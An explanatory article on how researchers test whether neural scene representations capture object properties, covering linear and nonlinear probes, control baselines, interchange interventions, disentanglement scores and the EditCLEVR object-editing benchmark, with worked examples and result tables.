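# Testing whether learned scene representations capture object properties by editing objects in the latent code

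## Scene codes, object properties and three claims to keep apart

A scene representation, or latent code, is the list of numbers that a neural network's encoder produces from one or more pictures of a scene. In many systems, another part of the network, the decoder, turns these numbers back into a picture or into another output, such as the answer to a question. Training adjusts the network until its output is right, but usually nobody specifies what each number should stand for. Researchers have to find out afterwards whether the code contains information about the objects' properties, meaning the facts a person would name on looking at the scene: which objects are there, their colour, shape, size and material, and where they are.

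Papers often claim that a scene code captures object properties. In *Neural scene representation and rendering*, Eslami and Rezende (2018) presented the Generative Query Network, which draws a scene from new viewpoints. They wrote that its code captures "object positions, colours and the room layout". One way to test such a claim is to replace the part of a code that describes one object with the part that describes another, run the rest of the network and look at the output.

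### From a picture to a code and back

Suppose a table has a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right. A colour image of it at 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. The encoder computes a much shorter list from them, say 256 numbers, and the decoder receives only this list. Suppose also that the decoder draws both objects correctly.

A red cube in the decoder's output doesn't show how the code represents the cube's colour, or even whether it does. The colour may be stored in one number or in a pattern across all 256, and the same numbers may also help to fix the cube's position or the sphere's colour. If every cube in the training pictures was red, the decoder may have learned to draw all cubes red, and the code would only need to specify that the object is a cube.

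### Three forms of code

The way to look for the cube depends on how the network arranges its numbers. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) compared fifteen kinds of image representation, which they sorted into global, object-centric and fixed-region codes.

A global code is one vector for the whole scene. Both the Generative Query Network and a plain variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress pictures and redraw them) produce one. When a scene contains several objects, the vector has to record which properties belong to the same object, which is known as the binding problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give an example in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If a code has one feature each for red, green, apple and pear, then a red apple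 beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. Similarly, "red, blue, cube, sphere" fits two different scenes on our table. A single vector can avoid this ambiguity with features for particular combinations, such as "red cube", but then it no longer represents the cube's colour and the sphere's colour in a common format.

An object-centric code gives each object its own vector, called a slot. The code is a table of numbers with one row per slot, where ideally one row describes the cube, another the sphere and another the table top. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely copied method for learning such a code, in which the slots compete for parts of the picture. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) writes the code as z = (z₁,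 …, z_K), with one z for each of K objects, and proves under what conditions a network can recover it. Slots in this style share one format, so any slot can describe any object, and the numbers that describe a cube in the first row should mean the same in the second. This makes slots the natural place to exchange numbers between objects.

A fixed-region code is a grid of vectors, each tied to a patch of the image. DINOv2 and CLIP, two large pretrained image encoders, produce codes of this kind. Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, take such grids as input, with the vectors arranged in a sequence and called tokens. The cube may cover half a dozen patches. When the cube moves, different vectors describe it, and Greff and colleagues point out that this makes an object's identity hard to follow.

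Slots do not clearly preserve more information about objects than grids of patch vectors do, though they seem easier to edit object by object. *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) connected both kinds of code to several language models and found that grids generally supported better answers than slots built on the same image encoder. It also tested how well an object's category could be read from each. With FT-DINO, a slot method, using seven slots, the category was read correctly from the slot 49% of the time and from a plain average of the patch vectors in the same region 61% of the time. With DINOSAURv2, another slot method, both figures were about 63%. The loss therefore depends on the method, and a test of object properties has to work on grids as well as slots.

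### Scenes with a known description

Much of this research uses computer-generated images in the style of CLEVR, a dataset that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built to test question answering. Its objects come in three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colours. For each of the 100,000 images, a program randomly generates a description of three to ten objects with their properties and positions, saves it, and renders the scene with the graphics software Blender.

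A stored description supplies the correct label for every property of every object, without a human annotator. Because CLEVR samples properties at random, an object's shape gives no hint of its colour, which removes the link that let our imaginary decoder paint every cube red. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether their questions gave away the answers. A model given only the question, without the picture, scored about 12.5% on colour and 33% on shape, the same as guessing at random among eight colours and three shapes.

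The main benefit for replacement tests is that a researcher can change one entry in the description, render the scene again and get the picture that should result. Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish (2026), in *EditCLEVR*, produced 20,000 such pairs of pictures, in which the second differs from the first in one property of one object, or only through the renderer's randomness. The drawback is that CLEVR's scenes are simple. Johnson and colleagues warned against treating success on CLEVR as an end in itself, since a system built for these scenes may fail on others.

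### Readable, separable, used

"The code captures colour" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Colour is *readable* if a probe can predict it from the code. A probe is a small model that researchers train on a finished network's codes without changing the network's weights. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes readability from the weaker condition that the code and the property share some information. In that paper, readability depends on the code, the family of probes allowed and the error tolerated. For example, a code might represent red as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and blue as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates red from blue, so a linear probe fails, but a probe that multiplies them gets the answer every time. Similarly, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that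 signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but need much further processing before a simple readout could find it.

A successful probe also doesn't establish what information it used. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover an object's usual colour from the codes of greyscale pictures. Those pictures contain no colour, so the probes must have used the object's category or something close to it. Recovering a colour from a code therefore doesn't show that the code captures the colour in the picture.

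Colour is *separable* if its part of the code can change without changing what the code records about other properties and other objects. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) formalise this idea in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They imagine a grid on which one object can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour. A code of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change affects only its own subspace.

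Raw pixels fail this test even though colour is easy to read from them. Shrink the table to two places, left and right, with a single object that is red or blue, and let the code simply store how much red and how much blue there is at each place:

| Object | Red, left | Blue, left | Red, right | Blue, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, on the left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
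| Red, on the right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the two red columns and subtracting the two blue ones gives +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one, wherever it stands, so a linear probe would score 100%. But turning a red object blue means changing the first two numbers if it is on the left and the last two if it is on the right, so no single part of the code can be edited to change the colour without first knowing the position. If someone treats the first two numbers as the colour and copies them from the code of a blue object on the left into the code of a red object on the right, the result is (0, 1, 1, 0), which describes two objects, a blue one on the left and a red one on the right.

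Colour is *used* if its encoding affects what the network goes on to compute. In a cleaner code of the same small world, one number gives colour (+1 red, −1 blue) and another gives place (+1 left, −1 right), so colour is readable and separable. If the rest of the network computes only whether the object is on the left, and does so from the second number alone, flipping the first number doesn't change the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states as a proposition that a readout can recover a property from a code even when setting that property to any value leaves the network's output unchanged. If we instead attach a decoder that draws the object, the network does use the colour in the same code, so whether a property is used depends on both the code and the computation that follows it.

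The three claims also don't form a sequence in which each implies the ones before it. For example, a decoder that displays the pixel code on a screen uses colour throughout, even though colour is not separable from position in that code.

Trained networks show the same gaps. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) examined three vision-language models whose middle layers contain correct answers that the models do not output. Overwriting those layers with values from another run did not change the output as expected if the models relied on them. The paper tested only standard patching of layers and attention heads, so a finer method might find a connection. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) got a different result for colour in diagrams. It used probes to find the positions from which the colour and shape of a diagram's nodes could best be read. Replacing the values at those positions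 with an average over the dataset lowered the accuracy of all four models on questions about them.

Behavioural tests alone can also reveal this gap. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) asked the model Qwen3.5-9B about the starting layout in 160 test cases drawn from 80 scenes. It answered correctly in 100 cases, but in 50 of those it then failed a task that started from the same layout. Stating the layout in the prompt fixed all 50 failures. The larger 27B model failed in 11 of 96 such cases. Because these tests do not examine the scene code, they cannot show where the fact was lost, but they do show that a model can report a fact correctly and still fail to use it in a task.

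### What replacement adds

A probe doesn't change the network, so it cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Overwriting values with an average, as in the diagram study, also erases whatever else those values carried, and we can predict only that performance will drop. Substituting another object's code allows a much more specific prediction, because we can say in advance what the output should become.

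The general form of the operation is the *interchange intervention*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines for causal models that have inputs and outputs and no feedback loops. The model runs on a base input, but some internal variables are fixed at the values they would have had under a different input, called the source. In a task from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, a model adds X and Y and then adds Z to the sum. With 4, 2 and 8 as the base input, the intermediate sum is 6 and the output is 14. With 3, 5 and 7 as the source input, the intermediate sum is 8 and the output is 15. If the model runs on the base input again with the source's 8 in place of the 6, the correct output is 16. Neither input produces 16 by itself, so a network that outputs 16 under this intervention has very probably used the intermediate sum.

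For scenes, we call the base the recipient and the source the donor. In our example, the recipient scene contains the red cube and blue sphere, and the donor scene contains a green cylinder. The procedure has five steps.

1. Encode the donor and the recipient, and keep both codes.
2. Locate the object in each code: the numbers that describe the cylinder in one, and those that describe the cube in the other.
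3. Replace the cube's numbers with the cylinder's and leave the rest of the recipient's code as it was.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited code, with its weights unchanged.
5. Compare the output with the scene that should result, here a green cylinder and the same blue sphere.

The form of the code matters most in step 2. With slots, one can pick the slot whose image region overlaps most with the object, which is roughly the rule in *When Slots Compete* (2026). On a grid, one can select vectors by position. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, copies the vectors at the rows and columns that contain the objects in question. Selecting by position can miss relevant information, however. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping only the vectors on two coloured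 squares did not reliably change a model's answer about their order, because background vectors also carried the order. A single vector for the whole scene has no obvious part that corresponds to one object.

Step 5 requires deciding in advance where the transferred object should appear. The Slot Attention decoder draws each slot separately, so a slot has to carry its object's position along with its colour and shape. If a cylinder's whole slot replaces a cube's, the cylinder should therefore appear where it stood in the donor scene, and a researcher who expected it in the cube's old place would score a correct result as a failure. In a CLEVR-style world, researchers can write the expected result into the scene description and render it, including the cylinder's shadow, for comparison. They can't do this with photographs. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World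 Scenarios* (2025) describes moving an object from one everyday photograph to another by transferring its slot, but there is no real photograph of the combined scene to compare with the result.

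## Reading properties out of the code with probes

A probe tests the first of the three claims, that a property is readable. For example, testing whether the 256-number code of our table scene contains the cube's horizontal position takes four steps.

1. Run the trained network, with its weights frozen, on several thousand scenes. Save each code together with the cube's position from the scene's stored description.
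2. Divide the scenes into a training set and a test set. All views of one scene go into the same set, because otherwise a probe can score well by matching a test picture to a near-copy from training.
3. Fit the probe to the training pairs.
4. Predict the position in the test scenes and compare the predictions with the stored values.

A linear probe predicts the position as a weighted sum of the code's numbers plus a constant, ŷ = w₁c₁ + … + w₂₅₆c₂₅₆ + b. Fitting finds the weights that minimise the squared error on the training scenes. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty λ(w₁² + … + w₂₅₆²) that discourages large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ. A nonlinear probe is usually a neural network with one or two hidden layers. For a property with a few possible values, such as colour, the probe gives each value a score and predicts the highest-scoring value.

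### Scoring the predictions

The usual score for a numerical property is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true position, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean position. The denominator is the error of a trivial predictor that ignores the code and always answers with the mean. Take four test scenes with the cube at 1, 2, 4 and 5, so that the mean is 3. The trivial predictor's squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. If the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5, its squared errors sum to 0.5 and R² is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. If it predicts 5, 4, 2 and 1, they sum to 40 and R² is −3. A negative R² on test scenes therefore means that the probe did worse than someone who never looked at the code.

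Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, use a more general form, skill = 1 − L_probe / L_trivial, where L is any measure of error. Skill equals R² when L is squared error and the trivial prediction is the training mean. For categories, they use the error rate, and the trivial predictor always predicts the most common value. The same accuracy can therefore give different skill for different properties. A probe that gets 90% of CLEVR's eight equally common colours right has a skill of 1 − 0.10/0.875 = 0.89, while 90% accuracy on the two materials gives 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If nine objects in ten were matte, 90% accuracy would give a skill of 0, because the trivial predictor would be equally accurate.

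### Choosing the probe, the layer and the target

A linear probe misses a property that the code contains in a more complicated form, such as the colour code described earlier, in which red is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A nonlinear probe can find such a property, but the more flexible it is, the more its success may come from its own computation rather than from how the code represents the property. Reporting results for both takes little extra work, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the probe's flexibility.

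Choosing the layer and the target takes as much care. Frey, Doeller and Barry (2023), in *Probing neural representations of scene perception in a hippocampally dependent task*, trained a network to recognise a scene from different viewpoints and applied linear readouts to successive layers. The layers imitate the path from the visual cortex to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places. An object's position on the screen became much harder to read in the later layers, while its position in the world was effectively readable only from one late layer. Probing a single layer could therefore suggest either that the network represents position or that it doesn't, depending on the layer and the coordinates.

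Some targets also need to be redefined before a probe can predict them sensibly. Viewing angles of 359° and 1° are almost the same, but a regression on degrees treats them as far apart, so the sine and cosine of the angle make better targets. "The cube's colour" is ambiguous in a scene with two cubes, so the researcher has to use only scenes with one cube or first match each object to its own slot or patch vectors.

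### Controls

The simplest control is to fit the same probe to the raw pixels. A code computed from a picture cannot contain more information about the scene than the picture does, so the encoder can only make that information easier to extract. If the probe already succeeds on pixels, its success on the code is little evidence of what the encoder learned.

The second control is an *untrained network* with the same architecture and random weights. Random networks can score surprisingly well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough random features, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth function of the input. They drew scenes with four people and two animals and probed DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, for the figures' twelve coordinates. The trained network scored an average R² of 0.88 and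 the untrained copy 0.33, but both probes used the same ridge penalty, which restricted the random features more. When they tuned the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy reached 0.66, which roughly halves the apparent effect of training. In one board game that Brodjian and colleagues studied, a probe read the board perfectly from an untrained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the regression, predicting the code from the coordinates. This separated the two networks much more clearly, with the coordinates accounting for 18% of the variance in the trained code and 2% in the untrained one. Although the probe had predicted the positions with a score of 0.88, more than four fifths of the trained code's variance had no linear relation to them.

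The third control, *shuffled labels*, pairs each code with the property of some other scene. A probe fitted to such pairs should do no better than the trivial predictor. If it does better, information from the test set has probably leaked into training. With video or other sequences, one should shuffle whole sequences of labels so that each keeps its pattern over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this on a task with a chance level of 0.5. The control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while the probes fitted to the correct labels scored above 0.999.

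Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal whether a probe is computing the property itself instead of reading it from the code, because even a powerful probe can't learn anything from fully random labels that carries over to test scenes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control for this problem. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of the word, in both training and test data. A probe can therefore learn these labels, but only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

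| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task. However, the large nonlinear probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also support a probing result when similar accuracy on an untrained network seems to undermine it. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

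For CLEVR, one could randomly assign one of eight "colours" to each of the 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour. A probe that scored far above 12.5% on these labels in new scenes would be memorising combinations, but how to interpret such a score is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% on a control task of this kind with a probe that works by prompting the model, even though its other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little. The paper questions the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. A code that identifies each word, or each combination of properties, makes memorising easier, so accuracy on random labels reflects the code as well as the probe.

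Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines a lower and an upper reference point in one formula:

share of headroom = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs gives, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The headroom is the gap between them. In Garg's main experiment, a network pools the results of several statistical studies. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 0.78 of the headroom before the change and 0.82 after it, so the lower R² doesn't show that the representation was damaged. Similarly, if the sphere hides most of the cube, a lower score for the cube's colour may only mean that the picture shows less of the cube.

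### A worked case: two Atari world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models, which are networks that learn to predict the next frames of an environment. Both were trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each 64 by 64 frame into a 4 by 4 grid of discrete tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts future tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise step by step, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again.

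The true positions came from the console's memory. Zhang saved 10,000 frames per game and fitted ridge probes and small neural networks at every layer, training on four fifths of the frames and testing on the rest, in five rotations. These are the R² values for Breakout, at the best layer of each model:

| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
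| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The paddle and score columns have the highest numbers but give the least evidence of learning, because a linear probe recovers both almost perfectly from the pixels, leaving little room for training to improve. The ball's horizontal position is more informative, since the probe fails on pixels but succeeds on both models. The ball's vertical position is only moderately readable.

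It is less clear how much of the ball result comes from training, because the control scores are lower than expected. With a suitable penalty, a probe on useless input should predict the mean and score about 0. Here the shuffled labels give about −0.5 and the untrained network about −1.2, which suggests that the single fixed penalty was too weak to keep the probes from fitting noise in these inputs. The pixel probe is especially prone to this because a colour frame of that size has 12,288 numbers, more than the 8,000 frames in each training set. A workable linear rule for pixels probably exists. In the empty band between the paddle and the bricks, weighting each pixel by its column number would give a total that rises roughly in step with the ball's position. The pixel probe's score of −1.31 shows that it didn't find such a rule, but a tuned penalty might well have narrowed the gap, as it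 did for the untrained DINOv3.

The best scores don't show how the results vary by layer, which is very little in IRIS and widely in DIAMOND. In IRIS, the part that compresses the frame into tokens already gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers stay between 0.84 and 0.85. The position is therefore readable before the part of the model that predicts the future. In DIAMOND, linear scores go as low as −1.45 in the early stages, peak at 0.81 in the bottleneck and fall again after it. At one of the later stages, a linear probe scores −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so anyone who used only the linear probe there would have concluded that the ball's position was gone. In Pong, which has no bricks, a linear probe scores 0.95 at the same stage.

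### Pushing the code along the probe's direction

Zhang also tried to show that IRIS uses the properties that probes can read. The weights of a linear probe define a direction w in the space of codes, and moving a code along w raises the probe's prediction. Zhang scaled w to length 1, added α times this vector to the hidden states at layer 5 of the transformer, and let the model predict the next tokens. Zhang measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For every property tested, the correlation between the size of the added vector and the KL divergence was at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

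I̶t is hard to get that conclusion from that correlation.

The KL divergence is 0 without a push and is never negative, so for small pushes along almost any direction it grows roughly with the square of α. Pushes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a correlation of 0.96 with their own squares. We should therefore expect a correlation of about 0.96 or 0.97 for any direction to which the output responds smoothly, even one unrelated to the ball. Zhang reports no results for a random direction as a comparison.

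The KL divergence also doesn't measure what changed in the prediction. If the direction sets the ball's horizontal position, a positive push should move the predicted ball right and a negative one should move it left, by an amount that matches the change in the probe's reading. But the KL divergence would be just as large if the ball vanished or the bricks changed colour. Since IRIS can turn its tokens back into a frame, one could decode the edited prediction and look for the ball.

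Zhang found that a push of 40 along the paddle's direction changed the prediction about sixteen times as much as the same push along the ball's (0.033 against 0.002), and suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But equal pushes don't correspond to equal changes of position, because a push of α changes the probe's reading by α times the original length of w, which differs from one probe to the next. A fairer comparison would move the ball and the paddle by the same number of pixels, as measured by their probes.

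Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, included the missing comparison with control directions in a related test. They trained three small models to predict moving objects, then measured how much predictions worsened when they suppressed directions aligned with their probes, random directions, or directions for the wrong property. The evidence was clearest for contact between objects during collisions. Suppressing the direction for hidden objects also made predictions worse while an object was out of sight, but the controls gave mixed results on whether the effect was specific to that direction.

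### Whether each number serves one property

A high R² also doesn't show whether the cube's colour and position occupy different parts of the code. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, get some evidence on this from the probes themselves. They fit one probe per property and record R_ij, the importance of the i-th number in the code for predicting property j. In a linear probe, this is the absolute value of the weight on that number. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' decisions that depend on that number. They use these importances to compute three scores for a code with N numbers and K properties.

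- *Disentanglement* is high if each number matters for only one property. Dividing row i of the importances by its sum gives proportions P_ij, and the score is D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij. It is 1 if number i serves a single property and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall score is an average in which more important numbers count for more.
- *Completeness* is high if each property depends on only one number. The formula is the same, but with proportions taken down column j and logarithms to base N.
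- *Informativeness* is the probes' prediction error, so in the original version lower is better.

Suppose a code has three numbers. The first two contribute equally to colour, and only the third encodes position. Disentanglement is 1 because no number encodes both properties. Completeness is 1 for position but only 1 − log₃2 = 0.37 for colour, which gives an average of 0.68. A low completeness score is not always a fault, because some properties are naturally represented by more than one number. A viewing angle, for example, is circular, so a code may reasonably represent it with two numbers that behave like a sine and a cosine.

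The scores depend heavily on the type of probe. Eastwood and Williams tested codes of ten numbers on pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour components. A variational autoencoder scored 0.67 for disentanglement with linear probes and 0.86 with random forests. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of probe can reverse a ranking. On photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with neural-network probes, a β-VAE, a variant of the autoencoder designed to separate properties, scored 0.46 and raw pixels scored 0.22. With random forests, the β-VAE scored 0.39 and the pixels 0.84.

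Two very different codes can also both score 0. Suppose colour and place are each +1 or −1, and a code stores their sum and their difference. Half the total of the two stored numbers gives the colour and half their difference gives the place, so linear probes recover both perfectly. Both numbers matter equally for both properties, so disentanglement and completeness are 0. Eastwood and colleagues use a larger code of this kind as a test case. The pixel code of the two-place table also scores 0 on both measures if the probes weight its four numbers equally. Subtracting 2 from both numbers in the sum-and-difference code turns a red object blue wherever it stands, but no fixed change to the pixel code does this. A low disentanglement score is therefore a reason not to swap single numbers, but it doesn't show whether an edit along some direction would work.

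These scores also summarise many scenes, so they can't show whether changing one object leaves the description of the others unchanged. In one test by Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish, on colour and shape combinations absent from training, linear probes on Slot Attention's codes predicted the edited property's new value correctly in 86.3% of cases. But they never predicted the whole scene correctly, with the edited property changed and everything else the same.

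## Changing one object in the picture and measuring how the code moves

A researcher can change one object in the picture and encode the scene again to test whether that object's description can change without the others changing. For the table with the red cube and the blue sphere, the test has five steps.

1. Render the scene from its stored description.
2. Change one entry in the description, such as the cube's colour from red to yellow, and render the scene again.
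3. Encode both pictures with the same frozen encoder.
4. Measure how far each object's part of the code moved.
5. Apply the same probes to both codes and list the predictions that changed.

If the code represents objects and properties separately, changing a cube's colour in the picture moves the cube's vector, leaves the sphere's vector where it was, and changes only the prediction of the cube's colour. Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish built EditCLEVR to test this.

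An older version of the idea compares averages instead of single pairs. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to grasp an object and whose code for the object's shape and position should not depend on its colour. The method averages the numbers that encode shape and position over scenes with a given shape and position, then averages them over those scenes with the colour also set to some value, and measures the distance between the two averages. The paper's interventional robustness score builds on this distance. Comparing individual pairs avoids a weakness of this approach, which is that movements in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

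The disentanglement scores in the previous section can't replace this test. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compared a range of such measures with the interventional robustness score and found that most correlated with it weakly or negatively.

### Why the picture comes first

Overwriting part of a code can produce numbers that the encoder would never produce from a picture. For example, copying two numbers of the pixel code put a second object into a one-object world. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common ways of editing internal values have this effect. It may be harmless if the rest of the network ignores the directions in which the edited code differs from normal codes. But it may also trigger computation that never runs on ordinary input, and the output can look right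 for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows beforehand which successful edits work for the wrong reason.

Paired scenes avoid the problem because the encoder produces both codes. They also supply a target for later edits. If overwriting the cube's colour works as intended, the edited code should resemble the code of the second picture. If recolouring the cube in the picture also moves the sphere's vector, replacing only the cube's vector will create a combination that the encoder doesn't produce.

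### The scene pairs in EditCLEVR

Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish presented EditCLEVR at a workshop in July 2026. Each of its 20,000 pairs shows a scene of three to six objects twice, with a mask that marks each object's pixels. The probes use 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. The other 9,000 form four test sets:

- 3,000 pairs with one changed property, drawn like the training pairs;
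- 2,000 pairs with no change except the renderer's random seed;
- 2,000 pairs in which the scene also contains an object of the same colour and shape as the edited one;
- 2,000 pairs with unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape.

The unfamiliar combinations come from a test Johnson and colleagues devised for CLEVR. In the training scenes, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test scenes, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both. Of the question-answering models they tested, the best on questions about objects' properties correctly named the colours of cubes and cylinders 85% of the time with the familiar colours and 51% of the time with the swapped ones.

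For the main comparison, Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish kept only the 327 unfamiliar pairs in which an object changes colour or shape and is a cube or cylinder both before and after. Most of these are probably colour changes, since a cube that became a cylinder of the same colour would have a colour that the exchanged palettes don't allow for cylinders. About a quarter of the 2,000 edits change a colour, and about two thirds of the objects are cubes or cylinders, which would give about 330 colour changes.

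### Measuring movement

The benchmark scales every object's vector to length 1 and computes the distance d between its positions before and after the edit. *Locality* is the edited object's share of the total movement:

locality = d(edited object) / sum of d over all objects

A second, coarser measure is whether the edited object's code moved furthest. *Drift* is the average distance an object's code moves when the renderer redraws the same scene without an edit.

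Suppose our table also has a green cylinder and a purple one, and we invent some distances:

| | Red cube | Blue sphere | Green cylinder | Purple cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube turns yellow | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Nothing changes | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The cube's vector moves furthest, and locality is 0.60/1.00 = 0.60. Drift is 0.52/4 = 0.13. The second row shows that the sphere's vector moves 0.18 even when nothing changes, so most of its 0.20 is not evidence that the cube's colour has leaked into it. Some movement beyond drift can also be legitimate. For example, a shiny sphere reflects the cube, so the sphere's pixels change when the cube turns yellow.

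Locality depends on the number of objects. In a scene with four objects, it would be 0.25 if all of them moved equally. Under the same assumption, it would average 0.24 over equal numbers of scenes with three, four, five and six objects. The baseline for the results is therefore 0.24, not zero.

Drift is harder to compare between encoders. If an encoder places all its vectors close together, drift will be small, but so will the distance between the vectors for a cube and a sphere. To interpret drift, one needs to know the typical distance between the vectors for different objects.

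### Measuring changes in what the probes predict

The remaining measures use one linear probe per property, which Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish fitted to the training pairs.

- *Target accuracy*: the probe predicts the edited property's new value correctly.
- *Preservation within the object*: predictions for the edited object's other properties don't change.
- *Preservation of other objects*: no prediction for any other object changes.
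- *Clean change*: the edited property's prediction changes to the correct new value, and no other prediction changes. The paper calls this ΔSGIA.
- *Exact change*: the prediction changes only for the edited property, and every prediction for the second picture is correct. The paper calls this SGIA.

Suppose the probes correctly detect that the cube turned yellow, but classify the sphere as matte in the first picture and metal in the second. The pair passes on target accuracy but fails on preservation of other objects and on both change measures. If the probes instead misclassify the green cylinder as a cube in both pictures, the pair counts as a clean change, because the error is the same in both. It doesn't count as an exact change, because the second picture is still misclassified.

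Exact change is a strict criterion. A scene with four objects, each with four properties, requires 16 correct predictions. If each prediction were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole description would be right in only 44% of scenes. A low score therefore doesn't mean that most of the scene was misread.

### What the benchmark found

For ordinary image encoders, the benchmark forms one vector per object by averaging the patch vectors inside a mask, using either the true mask or one from SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model. Slot Attention and DINOSAUR find objects themselves. DINOSAUR does this by applying Slot Attention to the patch vectors of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. For models that find their own objects, the scores on predictions count only pairs in which the edited object was matched in both pictures. This excluded at most 1.4% of pairs on the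 familiar pairings.

| Object vectors | Locality, familiar | Drift | Exact change, familiar | Exact change, unfamiliar | Clean change, unfamiliar | Target accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, true masks | 0.386 | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.135 | 0.310 | 0.787 |
| DINOv2, true masks | 0.381 | 0.230 | 0.634 | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.310 |
| SigLIP 2, true masks | 0.377 | 0.270 | 0.862 | 0.123 | 0.398 | 0.980 |
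| DINO, SAM 2 masks | 0.360 | 0.264 | 0.485 | 0.111 | 0.237 | 0.798 |
| Slot Attention | 0.437 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.163 | 0.863 |
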